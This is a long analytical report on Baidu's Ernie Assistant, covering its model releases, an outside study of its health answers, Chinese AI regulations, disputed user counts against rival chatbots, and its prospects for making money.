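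The Flash Preview followed within about a week. TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) identifies it as the first post-trained version of Ernie 5.5, meaning Baidu trained it further after the initial stage. It can take in up to a million tokens at once, enough for several long books. Xinhua's *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”，判断AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026), a report on Baidu's annual conference, called the model's benchmark scores "competitive", a more modest word than the company had used in January.

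Baidu released the preview's weights on 24 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026). Outsiders can now run and test that model, but this would not test Ernie Assistant itself, whose answers also depend on Baidu's search results, its instructions to the model and its content filters.

### An outside test of Baidu's health answers

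*Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (Zha and Chang, 2026) compares the AI answers in Baidu's search results with Google's. Zha and Chang, researchers at Dartmouth College, noted that most of what outsiders knew about Baidu's system came from Baidu itself. Their study does not cover the chat that opens from the central button.

The researchers chose 12 health topics, from diabetes and depression to abortion and acupuncture, and took the ten most popular Google searches on each, for a total of 120 questions. They had an AI model translate the questions into Chinese, asked native speakers to check the translations, and ran them on Baidu in May 2026. When they repeated searches over the month, the answers hardly changed.

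Baidu's most-cited source was Bohe, an independent Chinese medical website. It was followed by Baidu's own encyclopedia, Baike, and other Baidu services, including its publishing platform Baijiahao and Baidu Health. Google's most-cited source was YouTube, which belongs to the same parent company. Zha and Chang cite a 2014 study in which 32% of Baidu's ordinary search results led to its own sites, against 8% for Google.

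Baidu's preference for its own sites narrows the range of sources behind its answers, which already had fewer citations than Google's in every category. Answers on traditional Chinese medicine averaged about one citation each, so a reader checking a claim about acupuncture would typically have only one page to consult. The preference doesn't make Baidu's answers wrong, and an encyclopedia article may be a better source on hypertension than a video.

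Few readers are likely to check the assistant's sources. Zha and Chang cite research on Google in which people visited a source from an AI answer only about 1% of the time. A citation also doesn't guarantee that the source supports the text. In another test they mention, ChatGPT's search feature attributed 134 of 200 quotations to the wrong source. Baidu's error rate could be higher or lower, but the finding is a reason to check what the cited sources say as well as how many there are.

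The two search engines differed most over traditional medicine. Google gave an AI answer to roughly 90% of questions about common conditions but only about 42% of those about herbal medicine, acupuncture and cupping. Baidu answered questions about common conditions as often as Google did, and questions about traditional medicine more often. Its answers were more favourable to these treatments than Google's and also carried clearer safety warnings.

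Some of this difference may come from language. Zha and Chang compared Chinese answers on Baidu with English answers on Google in the United States, and Chinese websites are more favourable to Chinese medicine whichever search engine finds them. The questions were also translated from ones Google users ask, and people in China may word theirs differently. A language model scored the answers for tone and warnings, and a human reviewer checked a sample.

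The study can show that Baidu's answers rest on few sources and often include warnings, but it did not grade their accuracy, and the quality of an answer's sources does not determine whether it is true. To find out how often the answers are right, doctors would have to check them against medical evidence. Testing Ernie Assistant would also require follow-up questions, because a chatbot that starts with sound advice may abandon it when the user pushes back.

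### Chinese rules and refusals

Ernie Assistant must follow China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. If a service can influence public opinion, the provider must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. These requirements clearly cover Ernie Assistant, which is part of one of the country's largest search apps.

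The Measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid, among other things, content that calls for overthrowing the state or undermines national unity. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it and correct the model. The rules on accuracy are milder. A draft from April 2023 would have required generated content to be true and accurate, but the final version requires only that companies take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable.

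In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that set numerical standards for the political requirements. Providers must keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and culture. The model may refuse no more than 5% of those, so a company can't comply by blocking every question that touches on politics.

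When Ernie Assistant refuses to discuss a forbidden subject, the reason may therefore be the rules rather than a lack of information. Counting refusals would also miss cases where the model answers but leaves out whatever the rules prohibit. A good test would count refusals, check the content of the answers, and put the same questions to models from other countries.

A possibly related finding by Zha and Chang is that Baidu was least likely to show an AI answer on abortion, gender-affirming care and HIV, the three topics they had chosen because laws or official guidance differ between countries. Baidu may be cautious about such subjects, or its system may have found fewer usable pages. A missing answer in search results also differs from a chatbot's refusal, since the reader still gets the ordinary links.

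Another set of rules, in force since 1 September 2025, requires visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and hidden markers in the files' data. Labels matter more in search results than in a chat, because chatbot users know that a machine is replying, while someone reading a results page could mistake an AI summary for a quotation from a website.

### The complaint about Kimi

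The Baidu App also shows paid search results, which can be misleading. On 31 January 2026, a user posted a screenshot of a Baidu search for the official web version of Kimi, Moonshot AI's chatbot. The top result was an advertisement for a service called Panda Office. Moonshot AI then tried a search itself and complained publicly through Kimi's official account that the top four sites labelled "Kimi" were not Kimi.

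According to Deep News' *Kimi Publicly Calls Out Baidu*, users said they had paid Panda Office 199 yuan, about $28, believing they were buying Kimi's service, and could not get refunds. Baidu soon put Kimi's own site at the top of the results with an "official" badge, and the advertisements disappeared from the leading positions. Kimi's account reported that the problem was fixed. Deep News quotes no explanation or apology from Baidu.

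The fault was in the advertising, not in the index of web pages from which a search engine draws its unpaid results, so the episode is not evidence that Ernie Assistant would have sent anyone to the wrong site. It does raise doubts about how carefully Baidu checked the advertisers whose links appear in the same app. An industry insider told Deep News that a private complaint might have had no effect, while a public one brought immediate results.

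Baidu had faced much more serious criticism over paid results in 2016, when Wei Zexi, a student with a rare cancer, died after an ineffective treatment at a hospital he had found through a promoted Baidu result. Ten years later, people can get written answers to health questions from Baidu, and the Kimi case is a reason to check who is behind a link before paying for anything.

Deep News also asked Ernie and Kimi about the dispute, and both gave the main problem as a conflict between selling search positions and serving users. Ernie's answer was critical of Baidu, though one question is hardly a test. Han Bin, a lawyer Deep News consulted, said a search engine that carries a false advertisement shares legal liability with the advertiser.

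## How does its audience compare with those of Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek?

Doubao has the largest audience of any Chinese chatbot, and outside estimates for 2026 put it far above the 202 million monthly users that Baidu reported for Ernie Assistant. Baidu's figure is higher than most estimates for Qwen and DeepSeek, but it is Baidu's own count, so the order of Ernie, Qwen and DeepSeek is uncertain.

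### What the companies claimed in January 2026

Ernie Assistant had four main rivals: ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Yuanbao and DeepSeek, the chatbot from the start-up of the same name.

Three of these products had headline figures around the time of the Dow Jones story.

| Assistant | Users claimed | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | More than 100 million | One day |
| Qwen | More than 100 million | One month |
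| Ernie Assistant | More than 200 million | One month |

Doubao's claimed 100 million users is a daily figure, so it doesn't show that Ernie Assistant, with 200 million monthly users, is twice as popular. Because an app's monthly users can never be fewer than its daily users, the claim implies that Doubao has at least 100 million monthly users, but it doesn't set an upper limit.

A simple formula connects the two counts:

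average daily users = monthly users × (average days of use per person ÷ days in the month)

Ernie Assistant had 202 million monthly users in December. To make up a daily audience of 100 million, they would have had to use it on about 15 of the month's 31 days, on average. If they averaged three days, it would have had about 20 million daily users. Using a button in a search app every second day is a lot, so Doubao probably had the larger daily audience.

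The figures claimed for Qwen and Ernie Assistant are both for monthly users, which makes them easier to compare, but each company set its own rule for who counts as a user. The products also overlap. Someone who chooses a DeepSeek model in the Baidu App would count as Baidu's user.

### How QuestMobile counts users

QuestMobile estimates the audiences of all these companies, so its figures are better for ranking them than the companies' own. It gives few details of its method. In the notes to a report on smartphones, QuestMobile lists five in-house databases as its sources, including TRUTH, which covers mobile internet use, but doesn't explain how it collects the data.

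Research firms of this kind usually observe a sample of phones and scale up the result. If 12% of the phones in a sample opened Doubao in a week, and China had 1.28 billion mobile internet users, the estimate would be about 154 million users. This should work well for a standalone app, because opening it is a distinct event on the phone. The firms would probably find it harder to tell whether someone who opened the Baidu App also tapped the assistant's button.

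QuestMobile divides AI products by where people use them. 天天值得买's *QuestMobile 2025全域AI应用市场报告* (2026), a repost of one of the firm's reports, gives the figures for March 2025.

| Where people used AI | Monthly users, March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Standalone apps from internet and AI companies | 272 million |
| Phone makers' own assistants | 481 million |
| In-app assistants and other plug-ins | 584 million |
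| Websites on personal computers | 209 million |

QuestMobile estimates that 591 million people used a standalone AI app or a phone maker's built-in assistant that month. The separate totals for the two add up to 753 million because 162 million people used both. Those people make up about 60% of standalone app users.

The report justifies the categories by differences in what users need, and finds that people generally use standalone apps the most. Separating them also makes sense because a phone maker's assistant comes preinstalled, and a person may use it only to set an alarm. In March 2025, a single ranking would have put Huawei's Xiaoyi, with 157 million monthly users, and OPPO's Xiaobu, with 148 million, above Doubao, which had 115 million and went on to lead the market.

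In 2025 QuestMobile grouped phone makers' assistants with standalone apps, but by 2026 it reported them separately. Its mid-2026 total of 499 million for standalone apps should therefore be compared with the 272 million for standalone apps in March 2025. Comparing it with that month's combined total of 591 million would wrongly suggest a fall.

### Why was Qwen's figure so low in December?

QuestMobile's weekly ranking of AI apps for 8 to 14 December 2025 looks very different from the companies' claims a month later.

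| App | Weekly users, 8 to 14 December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Doubao | 155 million |
| DeepSeek | 81.6 million |
| Yuanbao | 20.8 million |
| Qwen | 8.7 million |

KrASIA's *Doubao tops China's AI app rankings* (2025) listed Qwen fifth, with AQ, an app from the payments company Ant Group, between it and Yuanbao. Ernie was not in the top five.

The estimate for Doubao fits ByteDance's claim. If 155 million people used the app in a week and 100 million on an average day, a typical user opened it on four or five days out of seven. Such heavy use is believable for the country's most popular chatbot.

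The estimate for Qwen is much harder to reconcile with Alibaba's claim of more than 100 million monthly users. A weekly count is normally lower than a monthly one, but this explains only part of the gap. Even if different people had used Qwen each week in December, the month's total at that rate would have been only about 39 million.

Rapid growth probably explains much of the remaining gap. Alibaba had relaunched the app only in November, and its claim came a month after QuestMobile's count. Another research firm, Xsignal, estimated that Qwen had 72 million monthly users in January, according to *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026), a Beijing News review of the first half of the year. Alibaba may also have counted people who used Qwen on its website or on a computer. Together, these differences could explain the gap without any of the figures being made up.

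Xsignal's estimate for Qwen then jumped to 322 million in February, during the Lunar New Year promotions, and fell back to between 170 and 190 million before passing 200 million again in June. Compared with Ernie Assistant's 202 million for December, Qwen was far behind in January, far ahead in February and roughly level by June. A ranking based on one month, especially that February, is a poor guide to the months around it.

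杜 and 罗 (2026), in *AI App月报*, reported that "Qwen" had dropped below ten million monthly users in July, to 8.71 million. Xsignal lists that product separately from Qianwen, Alibaba's main chatbot, which had 177 million. English sources call the main chatbot Qwen, so a translated headline could mislead readers into thinking Alibaba had lost almost its entire audience.

### Where does Baidu fit among in-app assistants?

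Ernie Assistant is missing from the standalone rankings because it is part of the Baidu App, not because QuestMobile found its audience too small. The closest category in QuestMobile's 2025 report is AI search inside existing apps, which had 338 million monthly users that March. The report listed general AI assistants only as phone apps and computer websites, so it would presumably have counted an assistant inside a search app as AI search.

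The 338 million includes users of other companies' search functions, so it doesn't measure Baidu's audience alone. But it makes Baidu's 202 million for December more plausible, since a category already that large in March could easily include a product of that size from the country's largest search company.

People used in-app AI search 35.2 times a month on average, slightly more than the 32.4 times for standalone AI search apps. QuestMobile attributed this to existing search habits. The result weakens the argument that people use an in-app product only when they come across it by chance, although the count may include ordinary searches that returned an AI answer the user hadn't asked for.

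*QuestMobile 2026全景生态流量秋季报告* (杨, 2026) found that AI search was still mainly an in-app product in September 2026. But in-app AI as a whole had 644 million monthly users in mid-2026, about 8% fewer than a year before, while standalone apps had grown by 85% to 499 million, according to QuestMobile. *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告* (杨, 2026) attributes this to better models and the spread of AI agents, which were changing how people use AI. It also found that search engines were losing both users and usage time.

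These trends are bad for Baidu, whose assistant is inside a search app, but they don't show that Ernie Assistant itself lost users. QuestMobile's in-app category also includes photo editors, translation tools and specialist advisers, and any of these could have caused the fall.

凤凰网's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) gives QuestMobile's estimate that the Baidu App had 640 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, ranking ninth among all apps in China. Baidu had reported 679 million for December, about 6% more. The small difference suggests that Baidu's count for the whole app is sound, but it doesn't verify its count for the assistant, which Baidu must be counting by a different rule.

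### The rankings by autumn 2026

Doubao widened its lead during 2026. Three research firms all put it well ahead, but their estimates of its audience differed widely.

| Research firm | Month in 2026 | Doubao | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestMobile | May or June | 382 million | 167 million | 130 million |
| Analysys | July | 338 million | 145 million | Not given here |
| Xsignal | July | 529 million | 177 million | 139 million |
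| QuestMobile | September | 419 million | 158 million | 123 million |

QuestMobile's earlier figures are more likely from June than from May, the date TechNode gives, because 杨 reports the same total for standalone apps in June and TechNode itself mentions how many users Doubao gained that month. The Analysys figures come from 김 (2026), in *中 AI 앱 시장, 월간 사용자 5.77억명*, and the September figures come from 观点网's *QuestMobile：9月AI综合助手用户达11.57억 同比增长44%* (2026).

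Xsignal's July estimate for Doubao was 57% higher than Analysys's, partly because Xsignal combines the app with the website. The firms may also use different samples and different rules for what counts as use. A lead of 20% or 30% for one chatbot over another therefore means little if the two figures come from different firms.

Baidu's figure of 202 million monthly users for Ernie Assistant in December 2025 is 21% higher than QuestMobile's mid-2026 estimate for Qwen, but a different counting rule could easily account for that gap. Doubao's lead is more secure. Even the lowest estimate, from Analysys, gave it 338 million, about two-thirds more than Baidu had reported for its assistant seven months earlier.

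The audiences also overlap. The user counts for Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek added up to 700 million in September, but QuestMobile, which counts each person once, put the total for all standalone apps at 546 million. At least 154 million of the 700 million must therefore be repeat counts of people who used more than one of the three. Market shares calculated from the combined count would be misleading, because someone who starts using Qwen may also keep using Doubao.

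The broadest count is from QuestMobile, which found 1.157 billion users of general AI assistants in September across apps, in-app functions and phone makers' products. That is about 90% of China's mobile internet users, so the count is of little use for comparing companies or showing which products people choose. Analysys put the audience for AI apps in July at 577 million, or 52.6% of mobile internet users.

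How often people use an assistant separates the products more clearly. The Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 published QuestMobile's averages for September 2026.

| App | Uses per user per month |
|---|---|
| Doubao | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek | 65.9 |
| Yuanbao | 38.7 |
| Kimi | 26.2 |
| Qwen | Fewer than 20 |
| Wenxin (Ernie) | Fewer than 20 |

DeepSeek had fewer users than Qwen, but they were much more loyal. They spent slightly longer in the app each month than Doubao's users did (136.7 minutes against 132.5). The Wenxin in this ranking is probably Baidu's standalone app, since the other products are all standalone. Its low score is a bad sign for Baidu's efforts to attract users to a separate chatbot, but it isn't evidence about the assistant in the Baidu App.

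### Were there only three contenders?

The claims made in January 2026 suggested that the market had narrowed to Doubao, Qwen and Ernie. QuestMobile's standalone ranking has DeepSeek in the top three instead of Ernie. The lists differ partly over what counts as a chatbot, and partly over whether a contender needs a large audience now or the means to build one.

There is a reasonable case for including Ernie in chatbot rankings. If 202 million people used the assistant in December, it would have ranked second in QuestMobile's mid-2026 table, behind Doubao and ahead of Qwen. A ranking that excluded it because of where Baidu placed the button would then be missing one of the country's largest chatbots. DeepSeek had fallen from 193 million monthly users in March 2025 to 123 million in September 2026. Yuanbao's audience also shrank, to fewer than 100 million by June, according to Xsignal.

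Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance also have other popular services through which they can promote an assistant, but DeepSeek does not. QuestMobile estimated that Baidu's products together reached 1.101 billion people in June 2026, about 86% of China's mobile internet users. Tencent has the same advantage on a larger scale, since its products reached 1.281 billion people, or practically all of the country's mobile internet users.

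The case against the three-contender view is stronger, mainly because of DeepSeek. In the December ranking, DeepSeek had more than nine times as many weekly users as Qwen, and nine months later its users still opened it more than three times as often as Qwen's users opened Qwen. With over 120 million monthly users and such frequent use, DeepSeek is plainly a contender, even if its audience has shrunk. Its place is supported by outside estimates of how many people opened an app they had chosen to install, whereas Ernie's depends on a company figure with no published definition.

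QuestMobile's November report described the competition over where people go to use AI as nearly finished, according to 观点网's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026). The winners it named were standalone products and system-level products that can complete a task. The second group probably means assistants built into a phone's operating system. Ernie Assistant fits neither category because it sits inside a search app.

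Baidu did have a strong position in one smaller market, AI agents for office work. Its agent, Baidu Dazi, came second in QuestMobile's September ranking of these products with 9.77 million monthly users, well behind Tencent's WorkBuddy (32.35 million) but ahead of Alibaba's Qwen office product (7.9 million). Dazi's audience had grown more than sixteenfold in three months, the fastest growth in the ranking, though from a base of only about 600,000.

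No single counting rule produces a list of exactly Doubao, Qwen and Ernie. A list of standalone apps would have to include DeepSeek and leave out Ernie. Counting assistants inside other products as well would add Ernie, but also Huawei's and OPPO's assistants, which each already had about 150 million monthly users in March 2025.

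## Did people keep using it after January 2026?

Baidu says that more people used Ernie Assistant on an average day in June 2026 than in June 2025, and that they exchanged more messages with it. Its results for the first half of 2026 included no monthly figure for the assistant, so people outside the company can't tell whether the monthly audience stayed at December's 202 million. The Baidu App, which contains the assistant, lost 75 million monthly users between December and September.

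### Cash for the Lunar New Year

In China, older relatives traditionally give young people red envelopes of cash at the Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February in 2026. Internet companies have adopted the custom to increase traffic, attract new users and collect those users' personal data, according to Caixin's *China's AI App Developers Lure New Users With Digital Red Envelopes* (2026).

A digital giveaway usually starts with a small task. An app might offer a few yuan, often a random amount, to anyone who asks its chatbot a question. It may then offer more to people who send friends a link, and each friend who opens it gets the same offer.

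Whether this is good value depends on how many people stay. If a company gives away 1 billion yuan and 100 million people take part, it has paid 10 yuan (about $1.40) per person. If only 20 million of them still use the chatbot two months later, it has paid 50 yuan for each user it kept. During the giveaway, the monthly count is a poor guide to how many will stay, because it includes anyone who asked a single question to get a reward.

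Tencent offered 1 billion yuan through Yuanbao, out of roughly 6 billion that the industry planned to spend on the competition in 2026. Baidu's campaign does not stand out in its accounts. Excluding iQIYI, Baidu reported 4.1 billion yuan of selling, general and administrative expenses for the first quarter, down from 6.5 billion in the previous quarter and 4.9 billion a year earlier. The giveaway's cost can't be determined from these figures, because companies can record cash rewards under other headings. WeChat also blocked Baidu's links, which made it harder for people to share the offer with friends.

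### What grew fourfold?

Reports that the assistant's audience grew fourfold during the campaign come from a Baidu announcement on 10 February, a week before the holiday. 环球网 reported that monthly active users had "同比增长4倍" since the campaign began. 同比 means "compared with the same period a year earlier", so Baidu was comparing early 2026 with early 2025. The claim does not mean that the audience quadrupled in the two weeks or so since the giveaways started.

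The campaign may have contributed very little of that growth. Strictly, the Chinese phrase means that the new total is five times the old one, though people also use it loosely to mean four times. If the assistant had 40 to 50 million monthly users in early 2025, its December audience was already four or five times as large, before Baidu had given away any money. Baidu did not publish its early 2025 figure or the new total.

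The timing also makes the result harder to interpret, because a 30-day count ending on 10 February would have started on 12 January and included many days before the giveaways.

Baidu announced even larger increases for some features. Use of the picture generator had grown 50-fold from a year earlier and the video generator 40-fold, while use of a phone-call feature, which could deliver New Year greetings to older relatives, had grown almost fourfold. The picture and video increases are probably so large in part because few people used those tools a year earlier, as Baidu upgraded the assistant's creative tools only in October 2025.

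环球网 took these numbers as a sign that people were moving from holiday curiosity to frequent use. It was too early to know, because the holiday had not begun and people could still have been coming for the money.

### Did the new users stay?

Baidu does not seem to have published a retention rate, which would show how many people who joined during the campaign were still using the assistant a month or two later. The best available clue is its next figure, from the results call in May. Robin Li told investors that daily active users had nearly doubled year on year in March, according to a software-generated summary on MarketBeat, a stock-market site.

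Monthly users rose fourfold while daily users only doubled, which suggests that the campaign did not create many regular users. Some of the extra people may have left by March, or they may have stayed but opened the assistant less often than the smaller audience of a year before. In the second case, the share of monthly users who came on a given day would have roughly halved. However, the two growth rates have different starting months. If the assistant grew quickly between February and March 2025, that alone would make the March comparison look weaker.

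A holiday audience can shrink quickly. Xsignal estimates that Qwen gained 250 million monthly users in February and then kept between two-fifths and half of that gain in the following months. Ernie Assistant might have done better, because its button stayed on the screen of an app that people opened for other reasons. It might also have had fewer new users to lose.

On the 26 February earnings call, a Bank of America analyst asked about the New Year competition. Julius Luo, who runs Baidu's mobile business, replied that some rivals had adopted "very aggressive market strategies" and that Baidu preferred to work from what users needed, according to Benzinga's *Baidu Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. He said the assistant had added almost 100 services that quarter, especially in health care, travel, education and e-commerce. He cited December's figure of more than 200 million users, although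 January had ended and a strong figure for that month would have been an obvious answer to the question.

### What can a growth rate show?

Baidu's first-quarter results gave a monthly user figure for the Baidu App but not for the assistant, and its second-quarter results did the same (Baidu, 2026). *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026), 中国商报's coverage of the third quarter, also gives a figure only for the app. Baidu switched to reporting growth rates for the assistant.

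| Period | Daily active users | Conversation rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | More than 12 million | About five times the year before |
| March 2026 | Nearly double the year before | More than triple the year before |
| June 2026 | 83% above the year before | More than triple the year before |

A conversation round is one message from the user and the assistant's reply. The June figures come from 证券时报's *百度文心助手升级任务引擎2.0 日活用户同比增长83%*, which reports that rounds grew by "more than two times". Read strictly, that means they more than tripled, and it matches the wording MarketBeat attributes to Li for March.

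The figure of 12 million daily users comes from Baidu's results call in November 2025, as summarised in StatementDog's *百度 (BIDU) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Other accounts of the call differ, but StatementDog's makes the most sense. AllMind AI's *Q3 2025 Baidu Inc Earnings Call*, a badly garbled transcript, has "the duo has surpassed 2 million", where "duo" is almost certainly a mishearing of DAU (daily active users). Yicai Global's *Chinese Internet Giant Baidu Turns Profits Into USD1.6 Billion Loss* gives 12 million but calls them paying subscribers, which seems very unlikely because Baidu had made Ernie Bot free earlier that year and Luo was describing how many people used the assistant.

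Ernie Assistant had 12 million daily users in the autumn and 202 million monthly users in December. At those levels, the average monthly user would have opened it on about two days in the month (12 million × 31 ÷ 202 million = 1.8). If the number of daily users had grown by half by December, to 18 million, the average would still have been under three days. Most of the monthly users were therefore occasional users, unless Baidu counted daily and monthly users very differently.

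Growth rates are useful for a product with seasonal swings. Comparing June with the previous June avoids mistaking the end of a school term, or a New Year promotion, for a lasting change. Besides giving no size, though, a rate can hide a fall during the year. The June figure of 83% could follow from any of these invented starting points:

| Daily users in June 2025 (invented) | Daily users in June 2026 | Compared with 12 million in autumn 2025 |
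|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 9.2 million | Down 24% |
| 8 million | 14.6 million | Up 22% |
| 11 million | 20.1 million | Up 68% |

In the first row, Baidu could truthfully announce growth of 83% even though the assistant had lost almost a quarter of its daily users since the autumn. If the assistant had more than about 6.6 million daily users in June 2025, then it had more in June 2026 than in the autumn.

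The figures do set a rough upper limit on daily users in June 2026. Luo described the daily audience as growing from month to month in 2025, so it was probably smaller in June than in November. "More than 12 million" presumably means fewer than 13 million, and an 83% increase on that gives fewer than 24 million. That would be well below the 100 million or more that ByteDance had claimed for Doubao by January.

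It is also unclear whether the number of daily users grew between March and June 2026. Its annual growth rate fell from nearly 100% to 83%, so it rose over those three months only if it had also risen by roughly 9% or more in the same period of 2025. That is quite possible, because the assistant was growing fast then.

The growth in conversation rounds is better news for Baidu. Rounds more than tripled in the year to June while daily users rose 83%, so the average daily user had at least 64% more exchanges with the assistant than a year before (3 ÷ 1.83 = 1.64). People who came for a single reward would have pulled that average down. Users may be trusting the assistant with longer tasks, but it may also be asking more questions or needing several attempts to give a useful answer. A small group of heavy users could also account for much of the increase.

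Baidu's omission of user totals is weak evidence that they were less impressive than the growth rates. The company may have dropped the monthly figure for a harmless reason, since daily use is a better measure of habit and by 2026 it was presenting itself to investors mainly as a supplier of AI cloud computing. But if Baidu wanted to draw attention to daily use, it could have published the number of daily users, as it had done in November.

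### The shrinking Baidu App

The assistant's potential audience shrank during these months. The June 2025 figure below comes from Baidu's results for that quarter, the next from the AllMind AI transcript, and the last from Baidu's Hong Kong filing, as reported in 东方财富网's *百度集团：第三季度AI应用收入26亿元* (2026).

| Month | Monthly active users of the Baidu App | Change from three months earlier |
|---|---|---|
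| June 2025 | 735 million | |
| September 2025 | 708 million | −3.7% |
| December 2025 | 679 million | −4.1% |
| March 2026 | 655 million | −3.5% |
| June 2026 | 644 million | −1.7% |
| September 2026 | 604 million | −6.2% |

The app lost 131 million monthly users in fifteen months, or 18%. The first part of the decline was probably seasonal, because the app also shrank in the autumn of 2024 and then recovered. Baidu reported that the September 2025 figure was 1% higher than a year earlier and that the December figure was unchanged, so the app must have had about 700 million users in September 2024 and 679 million that December. It then gained 56 million users in the first half of 2025.

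The app didn't recover in 2026. It lost another 35 million users in the first half of the year and 40 million more by September, when it had almost 15% fewer users than a year before. The trend changed in early 2026, around the time Baidu's rivals were giving away money to attract people to their chatbots.

The September figure of about 600 million users was also far below the roughly 700 million that analysts had expected, according to 凤凰网's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026). That forecast was an average of only two estimates, and meeting it would have required the app to regain more than 50 million users in three months. Poor or outdated forecasts therefore partly explain the size of the gap.

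As the app loses users, it is harder for the assistant to keep its audience. In December the assistant had about 30% as many monthly users as the app. With the app down to 604 million users, the same ratio would give the assistant about 180 million. To stay at 202 million, it would have needed about one user for every three on the app, leaving aside people who use it only on a computer.

Baidu's figures suggest that its app lost tens of millions of users in the year to June while the assistant's daily audience kept growing. This is possible because people who open an app once or twice a month are usually the first to stop, and they may never have used the assistant.

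### Why is the app losing users?

Baidu spent less on promotion in 2026, which may explain part of the fall. App companies commonly pay phone makers and app stores to install or recommend their products, and what Baidu reports as "channel spending" probably covers such payments. Channel spending rose in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, Baidu's selling, general and administrative expenses were 23% lower than a year earlier, and the company named lower channel spending as one of the two main reasons.

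Baidu doesn't publish its channel spending, so it's unclear how much of the app's decline came from reduced promotion. The other main reason it gave for lower expenses, a fall in expected losses from unpaid bills, has nothing to do with users. Its payments to partners that send it traffic fell in the first quarter and rose in the second, while the app shrank in both. If reduced promotion explained the whole decline, the loss would matter less than it appears to, because Baidu would have stopped paying for people who barely used the app. But Baidu may also have cut promotion because the people it was paying for no longer stayed, in which case the lower spending would be partly a response to the decline.

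The other main explanation is that people are leaving for standalone AI apps. QuestMobile found that these apps had 85% more users in mid-2026 than a year before, while search engines were losing users and usage time. The monthly count probably understates any such shift. Someone who asks Doubao nine out of ten questions and Baidu the tenth still counts as a monthly user of both, and drops out of Baidu's total only after a whole month without opening Baidu's app.

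Baidu had evidence to the contrary in late 2025. Average time per user in the app rose 2.3% in the third quarter, and Luo told investors that people who saw AI search results made 60% more queries. But with AI content on about 70% of result pages, people who search a lot are almost certain to see some, so their frequent searching may partly explain the 60% difference. Both figures also cover only people who were still using the app, and predate the steady losses of 2026.

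A third possibility is that Baidu lost some users by cutting low-quality content. Li told investors in May that the company was reducing such content in its search results. If it did the same in the app's feed, people who came mainly for sensational articles and videos might have opened the app less. Baidu has not given this as a reason for the decline, and it would be surprising if this change alone drove away 75 million users in nine months. Users moving to Baidu's newer products cannot explain much of the decline either, since its fast-growing office agent, Dazi, had fewer than 10 million monthly users in September.

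Competition from chatbots is probably the largest cause. Between June and September 2026, QuestMobile's total for standalone AI apps rose by 47 million people, while the Baidu App lost 40 million devices. The two changes may not involve the same people, and many who installed a chatbot surely kept Baidu. To measure how many switched, a research firm would have to follow the same phones over time and check whether their owners stopped opening Baidu after they started using Doubao, Qwen or DeepSeek.

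## Has the assistant made money for Baidu?

Baidu has not reported any income from Ernie Assistant, though the assistant may bring in some money through adverts and orders. The company's advertising revenue fell by 22% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and all the growth in its AI revenue came from renting computing power to other businesses.

### How a written answer can cost Baidu money

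Advertisers pay Baidu for each click, so its income from search depends on how many searches people make, how often they click on a sponsored link, and what each click costs. For example, if 1,000 people search for a used car, 60 of them click on a sponsored link, and car dealers pay 5 yuan per click, Baidu earns 300 yuan.

Now suppose a written answer fills the top of the screen. The sponsored links move down the page, or Baidu shows fewer of them, and some people learn what they wanted without clicking. If only 40 people click, Baidu earns 200 yuan. To get back to 300, it would need to charge 7.5 yuan per click or get another 500 searches.

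People who still click after reading an AI answer may be readier to buy, and dealers might pay more to reach them. People who like the answers may also search more often. Julius Luo reported 60% more queries among people who saw AI results. That increase would more than cover the loss in this example, but only if the AI answers caused the extra queries and those queries led to clicks as often as the others.

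Ernie Assistant's answers can cost Baidu advertising revenue when they cover subjects such as cars, loans or dental implants, but not when they cover facts that advertisers don't pay to appear beside, such as the birth year of Emperor Wu. A chat can cost Baidu more revenue than a single answer on the results page, since each follow-up question might once have been a new search with its own sponsored links.

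### How could an assistant earn money?

An assistant could include advertising in its answers. Someone who asks for a quiet hotel in Chengdu might see one that had paid to appear, labeled as an ad. The hotel might pay more for this than for an ordinary link, because the user has already described what they want. But people may stop asking Baidu's assistant for advice if they suspect that advertisers are buying it.

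Baidu's closest product is what it calls AI-native marketing services. These include agents (chatbots that answer customers for advertisers) and digital humans (computer-generated presenters that can sell goods in live video). Robin Li told investors in February that nearly three times as many digital humans were streaming on Baidu's platform in December 2025 as a year earlier, according to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *百度 (BIDU) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. But a business can use an agent or a digital human without using Ernie Assistant. Neither Li nor Luo described selling adverts inside the assistant's answers.

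Baidu could also earn a commission when the assistant books a flight or orders a meal through a partner such as Trip.com or Meituan. At a hypothetical rate of 3%, a 2,000-yuan flight would bring in 60 yuan, as much as 12 clicks at 5 yuan each. Luo said on the February call that gross merchandise value, the total price of goods sold, had shown "very strong" growth on Baidu's shopping tools since the previous quarter. Most of that money goes to the sellers, and Luo didn't give the total or Baidu's share.

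Baidu has tried subscriptions, but the paid version of Ernie Bot earned very little, and the company has promoted the assistant's new office agent as free. Luo described the standalone Ernie app as a place for experiments and saw "promising early signals" in its office features. People may be more willing to pay for those features than for conversation.

More use doesn't guarantee more income. Wenku, Baidu's document service, and Drive, its cloud storage, are the main products in a revenue line called AI applications. The share of their daily users who used AI features was 60.7% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, 凤凰网 reported, but revenue from AI applications was flat at 2.6 billion yuan.

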